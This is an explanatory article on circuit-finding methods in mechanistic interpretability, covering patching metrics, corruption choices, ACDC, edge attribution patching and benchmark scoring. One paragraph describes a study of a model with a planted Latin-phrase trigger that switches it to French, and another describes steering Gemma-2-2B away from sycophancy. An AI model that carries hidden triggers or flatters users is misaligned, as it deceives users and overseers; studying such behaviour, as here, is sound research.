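Zhang and Nanda argue for logit difference because it excludes heads that boost all names, which they say are important but should not count as part of the IOI circuit. They add in a footnote that a head unaffected by the intervention will not show up on any metric. Swapping "John" for "Mary" is unlikely to affect a head that boosts all names, which may be one reason the choice of metric made so little difference under the swap. Under noise, the average probability of the right name falls from 0.48 to 0.13, so heads that favour names in general can affect the score more.

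### Why probability hides negative heads

Probability also has trouble detecting heads that make the answer less likely. The patching effect is P_patched(Mary) − P_corrupted(Mary), and because a probability can't be negative, the effect can't fall below −P_corrupted(Mary). In the swapped sentence the model predicts "John", and "Mary" has an average probability of only 0.03, so the lowest possible effect is −0.03. The effects of all heads had a mean of 0.003 and a standard deviation of 0.015, which puts the cut-off at −0.027. To pass it, a head has to remove nearly all of the remaining probability of "Mary". Head 11.10 scored −0.022, so it removed about 70% of that probability and still was not detected.

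A low starting probability also hides weaker suppression. Lowering the logit of "Mary" by 1 divides the odds of "Mary" by about 2.7. This reduces a probability of 0.50 by 0.23, a probability of 0.13 by 0.08, and a probability of 0.03 by 0.02. Under noise, where "Mary" starts at 0.13, both negative name movers pass the cut-off.

Zhang and Nanda confirmed the problem with a stronger corruption that replaces all three names with unrelated ones. The original answer then has a probability of 0.0005, and the probability metric detects neither negative name mover. Logit difference can still detect them because it has no lower limit and includes a head's effect on the other name. In the swapped run, a negative name mover suppresses "John". Restoring its clean output makes it suppress "Mary" instead, so the logit of "Mary" falls and the logit of "John" rises.

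Dividing by a tiny probability causes the opposite problem. In a 2023 study of arithmetic, Stolfo and colleagues used a metric that includes the term

[P_patched(r) − P_corrupted(r)] / P_corrupted(r)

where r is the right answer. An increase from 0.001 to 0.011 scores 10 on this term, while an increase from 0.100 to 0.110 scores 0.1. Zhang and Nanda used the metric on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and got an extremely sharp peak at certain layers when they swapped the numbers in the problem. They traced it mostly to the small denominator.

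### What noise does to the heads

The strangest result in the six searches is the negative effect of head 0.10, a duplicate-token head, which normally helps the model. Under noise, it appears to harm performance when measured by probability or KL divergence. Its effect on logit difference is also negative, but too small to count. No negative effect appeared with swapped names.

Zhang and Nanda plotted the head's attention and found that its usual pattern largely disappears under noise. The head is in the first layer, so it reads the noised embedding directly. They suspect that an input so unlike real text breaks the head's mechanism.

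Zhang and Nanda looked for further evidence in the name movers, which on clean prompts give "Mary" an average attention of 0.58. With swapped names, the pattern is the same except that the two names trade places. With noise, the name movers split their attention almost evenly, giving 0.26 to "Mary" and 0.21 to the first "John". Zhang and Nanda take this as a sign that the mechanism is disrupted. But the even split is ambiguous on its own, because a name mover that worked perfectly would also attend about equally to both names if the model could not tell which one was repeated.

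Their next experiment is more convincing. They restored the values of the S-inhibition heads, which normally steer the name movers away from "John". With swapped names, this recovered the whole logit difference (a score of 1.04, where 1 is full recovery). With noise, the score was only 0.49, and the name movers' attention did not return to normal. GPT-2 passes information only forwards, so noise on a later token can't affect the first "John" and "Mary". The interference must come from something else that reaches the name movers at the end of the sentence. Zhang and Nanda offer a similar explanation but call their evidence tentative.

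The two corruptions also remove different information. The swapped sentence still repeats a name, whereas noise leaves no recognisable repeat. Duplicate-token head 3.0 shows up only under noise, which may be the correct result if the question is which heads detect that a name is repeated at all. A sentence with a third name, such as "When John and Mary went to the office, Alice gave a book to", would test the same thing using ordinary text. Swaps and noise therefore differ both in what they test and in how well they measure it, and it is hard to say how much of the disagreement comes from each.

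A negative patching effect can also be misleading in other models. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, studied an 8-billion-parameter model whose developers had planted a trigger, a Latin phrase that makes it switch from English to French. They replaced the trigger's embeddings with noise and restored one component at a time. Restoring any single MLP from layer 5 to layer 30 had a negative effect, between −5% and −20%. They attribute this to the mismatch between one clean component and its corrupted surroundings, not to the MLPs suppressing French. The evidence for real suppression is stronger for head 10.7 in GPT-2 small, because McDougall and colleagues also found suppression in the head's weights and in its behaviour on ordinary text.

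Swapping names reduces this mismatch but does not remove it. Both sentences are natural, but the patched run combines their activations in a way that no real sentence may produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many intervention methods push activations outside their natural range, and argues that whether this is harmful depends on the network and on the claim the researcher wants to support. Later work summarised in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) showed that patching estimates include interaction effects, which grow with the distance between clean and patched activations.

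### Which names to corrupt, and in which direction to patch

Zhang and Nanda also tried leaving the second "John" alone and corrupting the first "John" and "Mary", either by replacing them with two unrelated names or by adding noise to both. With either corruption, logit difference detected all three name movers and both negative name movers, but no other heads. It no longer detected the S-inhibition heads, which had been among the clearest results when the second "John" was corrupted.

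The metrics' results also differed more with replaced names than with noise. With replaced names, probability detected only head 9.9, KL divergence detected only the three name movers, and logit difference detected those three and the two negative name movers. With noise, probability and KL divergence each detected the three name movers but neither negative one.

Zhang and Nanda suggest that corrupting different tokens traces different information through the model. In this case the reason is probably that the corrupted sentence no longer contains "Mary". The S-inhibition heads carry information about which name to avoid and where it is. Restoring that information can't bring back the missing name, but restoring a name mover puts "Mary" straight into the output.

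The result also depends on the direction of patching. The name movers can pick "Mary" only if they have both access to the name and a signal about where to attend, so restoring just one of the two is not enough. Heimersheim and Nanda call this an AND gate. The table compares it with the OR gate and a third case from *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025). In each case, components A and B feed C.

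| How C depends on A and B | Restoring A in a corrupted run (denoising) | Corrupting A in a clean run (noising) |
|---|---|---|
| C = A AND B | no effect, because B is still corrupted | breaks the behaviour |
| C = A OR B | restores the behaviour | no effect, because B still works |
| C = A + B | restores part of it | removes part of it |

Zhang and Nanda used denoising in all their searches and left a comparison with noising to future work. Wang and colleagues had found the S-inhibition heads by noising, substituting activations from sentences with three different names. Zhang and Nanda's sentences with two replaced names also contain three different names, so the contrast between clean and corrupted prompts is similar. Wang and colleagues also isolated each head's influence on the name movers, which makes their method more sensitive, but the AND gate alone would cause noising to find the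 S-inhibition heads and denoising to miss them.

Heimersheim and Nanda give a simpler example in which a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron then combines the two words and raises the logit of "Prize". With random words as the corrupted input, noising shows that the head, the neuron and both word embeddings are necessary. Denoising identifies only the neuron, because its saved activation already reflects all the earlier steps. A component that passes a denoising test may therefore depend on many others that fail it.

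OR gates are harder for most automated methods. Chen and colleagues point out that these methods mainly use noising and also favor small circuits, so they tend to discard one of two redundant paths. The smallest circuit that reproduces the model's output contains every connection in the AND gates and additive gates, but only one arbitrarily chosen connection from each OR gate.

Chen and colleagues solve this by running the search in both directions. Connections found only by noising belong to AND gates, connections found only by denoising belong to OR gates, and connections found by both are additive. This works only if the two searches are equally strict, since otherwise some additive connections will appear in only one list. They report that OR gates in language models usually join backup paths with the same function, while AND gates often join paths with different, necessary functions.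 Their proofs assume for simplicity that each gate feeds directly into the output, so the results may not fully hold in a real model if later components compensate for a change.

### Factual recall and other tasks

The choice of corruption can also change where in a model researchers locate a capacity. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues corrupted inputs with noise to study how GPT-2 XL completes sentences such as "The Eiffel Tower is in". They concluded that the early and middle MLP layers retrieve the fact at the last token of the subject, here the end of "Eiffel Tower".

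Zhang and Nanda repeated the experiment with 145 pairs of factual prompts. The prompts in each pair have the same number of tokens but different answers, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and "Kinkakuji Temple is in the city of", so each could serve as the corrupted version of the other. They restored five neighbouring MLP layers at a time. Under noise, the effect of restoring them had a clear peak around layer 16. When they swapped the subjects instead, the peak almost disappeared on both probability and logit difference. Across different window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high under noise as under swapping.

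The metric affects which token looks important. Zhang and Nanda added up the effects at the last token of the subject and divided them by the effects at the middle tokens. With swapped subjects, the ratio was 4.33 for probability and 1.22 for logit difference. With noise, it was 1.74 for probability and 0.77 for logit difference, so in that last case the middle tokens mattered more. Measuring probability gives much more support to the claim that the model retrieves facts at the last subject token.

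Restoring several layers together also sharpens the peak. With noise as the corruption and probability as the metric, as Meng and colleagues originally had them, restoring single layers produced only a weak peak, while restoring a window of five layers produced a peak 1.75 times as high as the sum of their separate effects. Zhang and Nanda suggest that doing so may stop corrupted information from entering between the layers, or that the layers may do something together that none of them can do alone. In either case, the result is about a group of layers and is little evidence about layer 16 in particular.

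They do not claim the noise results are illusory. Noise also doesn't always give the sharper peak. When GPT-J did addition and subtraction, swapping the numbers concentrated the effect up to four times as strongly as noise. For multiplication, the two corruptions agreed closely. A researcher could not have predicted from the factual recall results which corruption would give the sharper peak in arithmetic.

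In a different task, GPT-2 small has to complete "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17" with a number above 45. Zhang and Nanda scored this by comparing the total logit of the later years with that of the earlier years, or by adding up the probabilities of the later years. Only heads 7.10 and 9.1 counted as helpful under both corruptions on every metric. Under noise, head 6.1 had a negative effect on logit difference but a positive effect on probability and KL divergence. A head could do this by raising the logits of all years, but those of the earlier years slightly more. This would make the model more likely to produce a later year while weakening its preference for later years over earlier ones.

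Some results depend less on the method. Zhang and Nanda also tested a four-layer model that fills in missing names in Python documentation, and heads 3.0 and 3.6 appeared in all six searches, usually with the largest effects. *Weight Patching* (2026) compared KL divergence with a score based on similarity to an internal vector, and reports that both identify the same attention heads and neurons. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) tried four corruption schemes on ESM-3, a protein model that detects repeated sequences, and concludes that the scheme affects how compact the circuit is more than it affects the mechanism. Components with large effects seem more likely to be identified again when the method changes, although neither 2026 paper tests the IOI heads.

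### When the contrast prompts do not match

Patching between closely matched prompts misses some components. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" misses components that represent the fact that the answer is a country. Prompts that differ in too many ways cause the opposite problem, because unrelated differences obscure the one the researcher wants to study.

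A test on Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google, shows how serious this can be. Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues (2026), in *CircuitSteer*, looked for the internal features behind sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's stated opinion. They used sparse autoencoders, which break the residual stream down into a large set of features of which only a few are active at a time. An edge connects two features in neighbouring sampled layers if both are active on the same prompt and they write in similar directions. The method then scores each edge by how much more often it appears on the target prompts:

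S(edge) = P(edge | target prompts) − P(edge | contrast prompts)

Saadatinia and colleagues built a vector for each layer from the highest-scoring edges and used it to steer the model away from the behaviour. The contrast prompts have much the same role as corrupted prompts in a patching experiment, although this method does not involve patching. To test how much the contrast prompts matter, the researchers changed them while keeping the target prompts the same. They also tried reshuffling the target and contrast prompts, and did the same for toxicity. The table gives the Jaccard overlap between the new and original edges (the number shared divided by the number found in either set), followed by how far steering reduced the behaviour.

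| Contrast prompts | Toxicity: overlap | Toxicity: reduction | Sycophancy: overlap | Sycophancy: reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original set | 1.00 | 0.167 | 1.00 | 0.070 |
| New sample from the same domain | 0.82 | 0.191 | 0.20 | 0.014 |
| Wikipedia text | 0.36 | 0.170 | 0.00 | 0.000 |
| General web text | 0.07 | 0.118 | 0.00 | 0.000 |
| Target and contrast sets reshuffled | 0.43 | 0.175 | 0.22 | 0.073 |

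For sycophancy, the search failed completely when the contrast prompts came from Wikipedia or the web. The target prompts are multiple-choice questions and these contrast prompts are not, so features that respond to the format stand out as much as features related to sycophancy. Saadatinia and colleagues conclude that the method can isolate sycophancy only if both sets of prompts have the same format. But a matching format may not be enough. A new sample from the same domain produced a reduction of only 0.014, below the 0.02 they treat as noise elsewhere.

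In the toxicity experiment, when web text was the contrast, only 7% of the edges overlapped with the original set, but steering still achieved about 70% of the original reduction in toxicity. The researchers attribute this to the averaging step, which can produce similar vectors from different features. A successful intervention is therefore weak evidence that the edges it used are the ones responsible for the behaviour.

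*CircuitKIT* (2026), a toolkit for finding and testing circuits, helps researchers avoid the simplest mistakes of this kind by separating corruptions that change the right answer from those that preserve it. Researchers use the first kind to discover a circuit and the second, such as a paraphrase or a distracting sentence, to test whether the circuit still works after a superficial change. The toolkit warns users who try to discover a circuit with a paraphrase, because the method would have nothing to detect.

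### Which advice corrects a fault

Zhang and Nanda recommend logit difference as the metric and swapped tokens as the corruption wherever a suitable swap exists. Heimersheim and Nanda also trust logit difference most when metrics disagree, and *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) describes normalised logit difference as standard practice.

The advice to avoid probability is sound, because a test of whether head 11.10 makes "Mary" less likely shouldn't depend on how little probability the corruption leaves. But this argument supports log probability as well as logit difference, since log probability has no lower limit either and would also reveal negative heads. In the toy example, log probability would still fall by about 0.98 when the researcher removes the head that favours both names, because it compares "Mary" with every other token.

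Researchers who prefer logit difference to log probability are choosing which question to answer. Logit difference is suited to explaining how the model chooses between two names, as Wang and colleagues wanted to do, but not how it comes to output "Mary" at all. Better measurement would not settle which of these capacities matters.

The wrong sign of head 0.10 and the failure to restore the name movers suggest that noise interferes with the mechanism it is meant to reveal. This is a good reason to swap tokens instead, since that keeps the text natural. But many different swaps would keep it natural, and researchers still have to choose whether to replace the second "John" with "Mary" or "Alice".

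Noising and denoising test different things, so a negative result from one should not be treated as a negative result from the other. For example, restoring the S-inhibition heads could not bring back a missing name, but this does not show that the heads do nothing.

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend using several metrics, since calculating them takes little compute once the model has run. They consider agreement among the metrics stronger evidence than any single score.

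## Automated circuit discovery and the score it optimises

A researcher reading patching results can compare several metrics before deciding whether a head matters. A circuit-search algorithm makes that decision thousands of times without human review, so it needs a single score and a rule for applying it. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) introduced such an algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. They divide circuit research into three steps: choosing a behaviour with its prompts and metric, choosing how finely to divide the network, and patching repeatedly to remove unnecessary parts. ACDC automates the third step and leaves the first two to the researcher.

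### How ACDC deletes edges

ACDC tests edges, not whole heads. GPT-2 small has about 32,000 edges, counting the connections to a head's queries, keys and values separately. We write G for the full network and H for the circuit under construction.

1. H starts out as the whole of G. The algorithm runs the model on the corrupted prompts and saves every activation.
2. It starts at the output and works back towards the input. At each component v, it goes through the earlier components that v reads from.
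3. For each such component w, it temporarily cuts the edge from w to v. This means that v receives w's output from the corrupted prompt, while other components can still read w's normal output.
4. It deletes the edge for good if D(G ‖ H_new) − D(G ‖ H) < τ, and otherwise restores it.

D is the KL divergence between the full model's predictions and the circuit's, averaged over the prompts, and τ is a threshold the researcher sets. A higher τ gives a smaller circuit.

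Deleted edges keep their corrupted values for the rest of the search, so ACDC makes its later decisions in a partly corrupted network. The threshold τ limits the damage from each deletion but not the total, so ACDC will accept a long series of deletions that each do slightly less damage than τ. The search order can also matter. On one task, Conmy and colleagues got better results by going through the heads in each layer in ascending instead of descending order.

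### One deletion under two scores

In the earlier toy example with a vocabulary of three tokens, the full model gives "Mary" a logit of 3, "John" 0 and "the" 2. Suppose ACDC has just started and is examining the edge from a negative head to the output. On the clean prompt, the head lowers the logit of "Mary" by 1, and on the corrupted prompt it affects none of the three logits.

| | Mary | John | the | P(Mary) | Logit difference | KL divergence from the full model |
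|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge intact | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0.71 | 3 | 0 |
| Edge cut | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0.87 | 4 | 0.089 |

The KL divergence with the edge cut is

0.705 · ln(0.705/0.867) + 0.035 · ln(0.035/0.016) + 0.259 · ln(0.259/0.117) ≈ −0.145 + 0.028 + 0.206 ≈ 0.089

With τ = 0.0575, the value in the paper's main IOI run, ACDC keeps the edge because 0.089 is above the threshold.

ACDC minimises its score, so when it uses logit difference, the score is the negative of that difference. Cutting the edge changes the score from −3 to −4. This change of −1 is below every positive threshold τ, so ACDC always deletes the edge.

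Under KL divergence, whether ACDC keeps an edge also depends on what it has already deleted. Suppose ACDC had earlier deleted a head that adds 1 to the "Mary" logit. The circuit's logits are then 2, 0 and 2, and its divergence from the full model is 0.115. Cutting the negative head's edge brings "Mary" back to 3 and the divergence down to zero, so ACDC deletes this edge too. The circuit now reproduces the model's output exactly on this prompt but omits two heads that both affected the answer.

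### Recovering published circuits

Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC mainly by checking whether it could find circuits that researchers had already found by hand. For IOI they used 50 prompts from a single template, with three-name sentences as the corrupted prompts. The main run returned nine heads, all among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had identified. For the greater-than task, where the model has to complete a year with a later one, the score was the probability of the valid years minus the probability of the invalid ones, not KL divergence. In that run ACDC kept 68 edges, which all belong to the published circuit and cover all five of its component types.

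Testing an algorithm at a single well-chosen threshold can make it look better than it is, so the researchers varied τ and recorded how many of the reference circuit's edges ACDC found and how many other edges it wrongly included. The area under the resulting curve is 1 for perfect recovery and about 0.5 for guessing, though they interpolated between thresholds pessimistically, which lowers the figures. The task score is logit difference for IOI and docstring completion (filling in a variable name in Python documentation), and probability difference for greater-than.

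| Task | KL, corrupted activations | Task score, corrupted activations | KL, zeros | Task score, zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.869 | 0.589 | 0.539 | 0.447 |
| Greater-than | 0.853 | 0.461 | 0.701 | 0.491 |
| Docstring | 0.982 | 0.972 | 0.906 | 0.929 |

On IOI and greater-than, ACDC loses most of its advantage over guessing when the task score replaces KL divergence, at least with corrupted activations. The docstring results hardly change. Corrupted activations also give better results than zeros in almost every case in the table. On two small transformers compiled from known programs, however, ACDC recovers the reference circuits perfectly with zeros and does badly with corrupted activations, although later work disputes those reference circuits.

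The metric changes which algorithm looks best. Conmy and colleagues compared ACDC with Subnetwork Probing, which learns a mask over the network's components, and with HISP, which ranks components by gradients. For IOI with corrupted activations, ACDC scores highest under KL divergence (0.869), followed by Subnetwork Probing (0.823) and HISP (0.789). The order reverses under logit difference, with HISP at 0.836, Subnetwork Probing at 0.707 and ACDC at 0.589.

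All of these figures measure how well a method recovers the published circuit, which Conmy and colleagues warn may contain superfluous edges and lack important ones. In their docstring measurements, the full model has a mean logit difference of 0.48, but the reference circuit has −1.6, so on average the circuit alone gives a wrong variable name a higher logit than the correct one. The ACDC circuit that best matches the reference has 34 edges and a logit difference of −1.7. At a lower threshold, ACDC returned a circuit with 258 edges and a logit difference of 0.58, much closer to the full model's. The highest areas in the table are therefore for recovering a circuit that cannot do the task when everything else is corrupted.

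### Negative heads and circuits that outperform the model

With logit difference, ACDC did not find the negative name movers at any threshold τ, as the toy example would predict. Using KL divergence, it still missed them in the main IOI run and found them only when the researchers lowered τ to about 0.004. The resulting circuit had 443 edges and included heads such as 9.2 and 11.11 that are not in the published circuit.

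Deleting negative heads raises the logit difference, and a search that maximises this metric favours such deletions even when the result exceeds the full model's value. On IOI, some circuits had logit differences above 15, compared with about 4 for the full model. This happened only in circuits with relatively few edges. KL divergence does not reward overshooting, because it penalises a circuit for assigning "Mary" either more or less probability than the full model does.

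It might seem easy to fix logit difference by asking the circuit to match the model's value instead of maximising it. The deletion rule would then be

|LD(H_new) − LD(G)| − |LD(H) − LD(G)| < τ

Conmy and colleagues found that trying to match the circuit's logit difference to the model's was unstable. In an early version of ACDC, the circuit's logit difference ranged from 1.5 to 5.0 within a single run, while the model's was 3.55. Suppose an edge contributes 1 to the logit difference. If the circuit's logit difference is 3, cutting the edge lowers it to 2, further from the model's, so ACDC keeps the edge. If it is 5, cutting the same edge lowers it to 4, closer to the model's, so ACDC deletes the edge. Whether ACDC keeps the edge therefore depends on when in the run it tests it, even though the edge's contribution is the same.

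"Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability" also tests whether the algorithms could find a circuit where none should exist. The researchers shuffled the weights of a small model so that it could no longer continue repeated sequences, then searched it for a circuit that reproduced the original model's output. ACDC mostly failed, as it should. Subnetwork Probing and HISP made some progress when they replaced activations with zeros, which suggests they can improve a score without finding a mechanism.

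Conmy and colleagues prefer KL divergence as the "least flawed" of the metrics they tried. A researcher who cares only about the model's preference for "Mary" could still choose logit difference, but would have to explain why a circuit with a logit difference of 15 is a good account of a model whose logit difference is 4.

### Faster approximations

ACDC needs a separate run of the model for every edge it tests, which is slow in a large network. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effects of all the edges at once. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, score an edge e as

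(e_corrupted − e_clean) · ∂L/∂e

where L is the metric and the gradient comes from the clean run. The gradient measures how sensitive the metric is to a tiny change in the edge's activation, and EAP assumes that this sensitivity stays constant all the way to the corrupted value. Two forward passes and one backward pass give the scores for every edge. The algorithm then ranks the edges by absolute score and keeps as many from the top as the researcher wants.

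This shortcut rules out KL divergence as the metric. On the clean run the patched and unpatched models are the same, so the divergence is at its minimum and its gradient is zero for every edge. In the toy example, the gradient with respect to the logit of "Mary" is P(Mary) − 0.705. It is 0 on the clean run and −0.24 after the logit falls by 1, but EAP uses only the clean-run gradient. Syed and colleagues therefore used the task scores instead.

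EAP recovered the published circuits better than ACDC on two of three tasks, but it approximates the true patching effects poorly. On the docstring task, its scores explained only 27% of the variance in those effects and tended to overstate them. Syed and colleagues were surprised that such a rough approximation worked, and suggest running EAP first, then ACDC on what remains.

*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) deals with the zero gradient by using integrated gradients. Its method, EAP-IG, blends the embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts in several proportions, computes a gradient for each blend, and averages the results. Five blends are enough in practice. The gradient of KL divergence is not zero at these blends, so EAP-IG can use either kind of score.

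Hanna and colleagues also stopped judging circuits by their overlap with published ones. The circuits found by EAP and EAP-IG both overlap heavily with the reference circuits, but on many tasks EAP-IG's circuits reproduce the model's behaviour more closely when the researchers corrupt everything outside the circuit. A circuit can share most of its components with the reference and still lack a connection it needs.

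The treatment of negative components also matters when the algorithm ranks edges, because the same scores can give two different circuits. Hanna and colleagues select edges by absolute score. They note that selecting the highest signed scores would give a circuit that performs the task better but leaves out components that matter because they hurt performance.

### A benchmark with two scores

In the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*), Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers had been using "faithfulness" for two different goals. One is to find the components that help a model perform a task, and the other is to find every component that affects performance, for better or worse. They consider both goals legitimate and give each its own score.

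Both scores start from the share of the model's logit difference that a circuit C recovers:

f(C) = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(N) − m(∅)]

Here m is the logit difference, N is the full model, and ∅ is the model with every component ablated. The benchmark calculates f for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them, and then summarises the curve in two ways:

CPR = ∫ f(C_k) dk

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(C_k)| dk

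where C_k is the circuit with a proportion k of the edges. CPR, the circuit performance ratio, is the area under the curve, and higher is better. CMD, the circuit-model distance, is the area between the curve and 1, and lower is better. If one method's circuits recover 90% of the model's logit difference at every size and another's recover 150%, the second wins on CPR (1.5 against 0.9) and the first wins on CMD (0.1 against 0.5).

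CMD is still less strict than KL divergence, because it compares only the logit difference and so ignores anything that affects both names' logits equally. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that "the metric defines the task". They say much the same of the corrupted prompts, which they fix in advance so that every method is tested on the same contrast.

In the original results, EAP-IG did best on average on both CMD and CPR, but some other methods ranked differently on the two scores. Uniform gradient sampling was competitive on CMD but less so on CPR, as one would expect from a method that trains a mask to preserve the model's behaviour.

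Rankings diverged further in a public competition on the benchmark. According to Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, the strongest CMD results came from a method by Nikankin and colleagues that drops edges whose scores change sign when the data are resampled. The strongest CPR results came from an ensemble that averages four existing methods. The organisers concluded that there was no clear winner and that the best method seems to depend on the metric. The reversal is easy to see for Llama-3.1 8B on multiple-choice questions:

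| Method | CMD (lower is better) | CPR (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.09 | 1.00 |
| EAP-IG, blending activations | 0.13 | 0.79 |
| EAP-IG, blending inputs | 0.14 | 1.05 |
| EAP with mean ablation | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Nikankin and colleagues | 0.45 | 1.22 |

The method that usually did well on CMD has the worst CMD of the five here, but the best CPR. Small gaps in the table mean little, because the test set has only 50 questions and the benchmark's original paper reported a CMD of 0.18 for EAP on the same model and task. On IOI in GPT-2 small, eight methods have nearly the same CMD (0.02 or 0.03), but their CPR ranges from 1.20 to 2.43.

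Those last figures can't describe the same circuits. CPR is the area under a curve and CMD is the area between that curve and 1, so CMD must be at least as large as the difference between CPR and 1. Circuits with a CPR of 2.43 must therefore have a CMD of at least 1.43, but the ensemble with that CPR has a listed CMD of 0.03. The two tables must score different circuits under the same method's name, probably because one takes the edges with the highest signed scores and the other takes those with the highest absolute scores. If so, the benchmark accepts a different set of components for each metric.

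Both scores also give little weight to small circuits. Under the benchmark's averaging rule, the circuit with half of the model's edges accounts for 40% of the total weight, while the circuits with 5% of the edges or fewer together account for about 7%. Yet Hanna and colleagues were looking for circuits with 1–2% of the edges, because larger ones are hard to interpret. A method can therefore do well on CPR and CMD without being good at finding circuits small enough for a person to study.

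### Results from 2026

*Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) shows the sharpest disagreement between the two scores. It compares the authors' own method, JuntaLearner, with another from 2026, Matryoshka Attribution, on twelve combinations of model and task from the benchmark. Matryoshka Attribution has the higher CPR, mostly because its circuits overshoot the model. But its CMD is far worse, averaging about 0.92 against 0.24 for JuntaLearner (calculated from totals for 1 − CMD of 1.0 and 9.1 over the twelve combinations). Random circuits had a CMD between 0.68 and 0.75 in the benchmark's original paper. Those circuits were made up of edges and JuntaLearner's comparison uses whole components, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but circuits with the highest CPR can evidently be very far from matching the model.

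Vaidyanathan and colleagues propose a third summary that caps f at 1 and averages over circuit size on a logarithmic scale, which gives small circuits more weight. They illustrate it with two curves for subject-verb agreement in Qwen3-1.7B. The first shows recovery of the behaviour from the smallest circuits onwards. The second stays at zero until the circuit has about 1% of the components, then rises above 1. The second curve scores slightly higher on CPR (1.01 against 0.94) and 1 − CMD (0.95 against 0.94), but the first scores much higher on the new summary (0.76 against 0.59).

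They also run a removal test, which corrupts the circuit itself. Matryoshka Attribution beats JuntaLearner's default version on faithfulness in 8 of 15 combinations of model and task, but loses on the removal test in 12. Each method wins more often on the test that resembles its training. Matryoshka Attribution learns by corrupting everything outside the circuit, while JuntaLearner learns by corrupting the circuit.

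Researchers have not settled on one way of reporting results. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) reports both CPR and CMD, with results comparable to those of EAP and EAP-IG, while *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports only CMD in its benchmark comparison. *IBCircuit* (2026) still tests for recovery of published circuits, and does better than the older methods on IOI but worse than ACDC on greater-than. The paper suggests that greater-than may be harder to learn from because many different years are correct. *CircuitKIT* separately reports recovery of behaviour, overlap between circuits and ablation effects, because they need not agree.

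A model's mistakes help separate the two goals, because a circuit that corrects a mistake performs the task better but explains the model worse. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) splits the benchmark's test questions by whether the model answers them correctly. Llama-3.1 gets 122 of the 586 harder science questions wrong, and an average over all 586 can hide how well a circuit accounts for those errors.

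## One circuit rescored, and a compiled model with two correct circuits

Changing the score can make a search return a different circuit. A fixed circuit can also get very different scores, depending on how a researcher disables the rest of the model. Miller and colleagues showed this with the 26-head IOI circuit, which Wang and colleagues had scored at 87%. Miller's team kept the same circuit and still measured logit difference, but varied the ablation and how they averaged over prompts.

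They identify six choices that every such test involves: how finely to divide the model; whether to ablate components, edges or whole paths from input to output; what value to substitute; at which token positions to substitute it; whether to corrupt a clean run or restore a corrupted one; and whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it. Of the seven earlier studies they reviewed, no two made all six choices the same way.

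### Rescoring the IOI circuit

The score is the circuit's logit difference as a percentage of the full model's:

100 · LD_circuit / LD_model

At 100%, the circuit scores "Mary" above "John" by the same margin as the model does. Above 100% the margin is larger, and below 0% the circuit scores "John" higher. In the original test, Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of heads outside the circuit with their averages over three-name (ABC) sentences. They also ablated the circuit's own heads at token positions where the circuit does not use them.

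| Change to the original test | What happened to the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges outside the circuit instead of heads | rose to a median well over 100% |
| Substitute activations from one ABC sentence instead of an average | fell |
| Ablate at every token position, not just those the circuit specifies | fell |
| Average over more ABC sentences | rose steadily |
| Separate the two name orders | higher when the subject comes first |
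| Calculate a percentage for each prompt, then average | rose substantially |

Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of edges but tested it by ablating heads. Ablating heads leaves every connection between two of the circuit's heads in place, including some that the circuit does not contain, such as those from the previous-token heads to the name movers. In a blog post about the paper, Miller and colleagues put the average score at close to 150% after cutting these connections too. That is a worse match, about 50 points from the full model, compared with 13 points for the 87% measured by ablating heads. The extra connections presumably lower the logit difference on balance, so leaving them in made the circuit look closer to the model than it is.

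The score rises with the number of ABC sentences averaged. Wang and colleagues averaged over about seven per template, and Miller and colleagues could reproduce the 87% with about four. Miller and colleagues suspect that the small number was an oversight, because the public code divides the requested number of sentences among the templates, so a request for 100 would leave six or seven for each of the 15. They think the score rises because an average over a few sentences still favours particular names and pushes the model towards particular wrong answers, while a larger average only removes information.

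Resampling fits the same pattern, because taking an activation from one ABC sentence amounts to averaging over a single sentence. It gave lower scores than averaging, but the difference was statistically significant only for heads, not for edges.

The original 87% is also an average over two kinds of sentence, and it doesn't describe either kind very well. The circuit scores higher on sentences like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" than on the same sentences with "Mary and John" in the first clause.

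Miller and colleagues think some of these choices have a right answer. In their view, researchers who define a circuit as a set of edges should test it by ablating edges, and if they specify token positions, the test should use those positions. By that standard, the score near 150% comes from a better test of the published hypothesis than the 87% does. They see no clearly correct method for other choices, such as whether to average or resample.

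The same change to the test can raise one circuit's score and lower another's. For the docstring circuit in a four-layer model, the original test resampled the heads outside the circuit, and the circuit ranked the right variable name first on 58% of prompts, against 56% for the full model. Respecting the token positions that the circuit specifies lowered its score sharply, although it had raised the score for IOI. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges, the docstring circuit scored much better with averaging than with resampling. No fixed correction would therefore convert one method's scores into another's.

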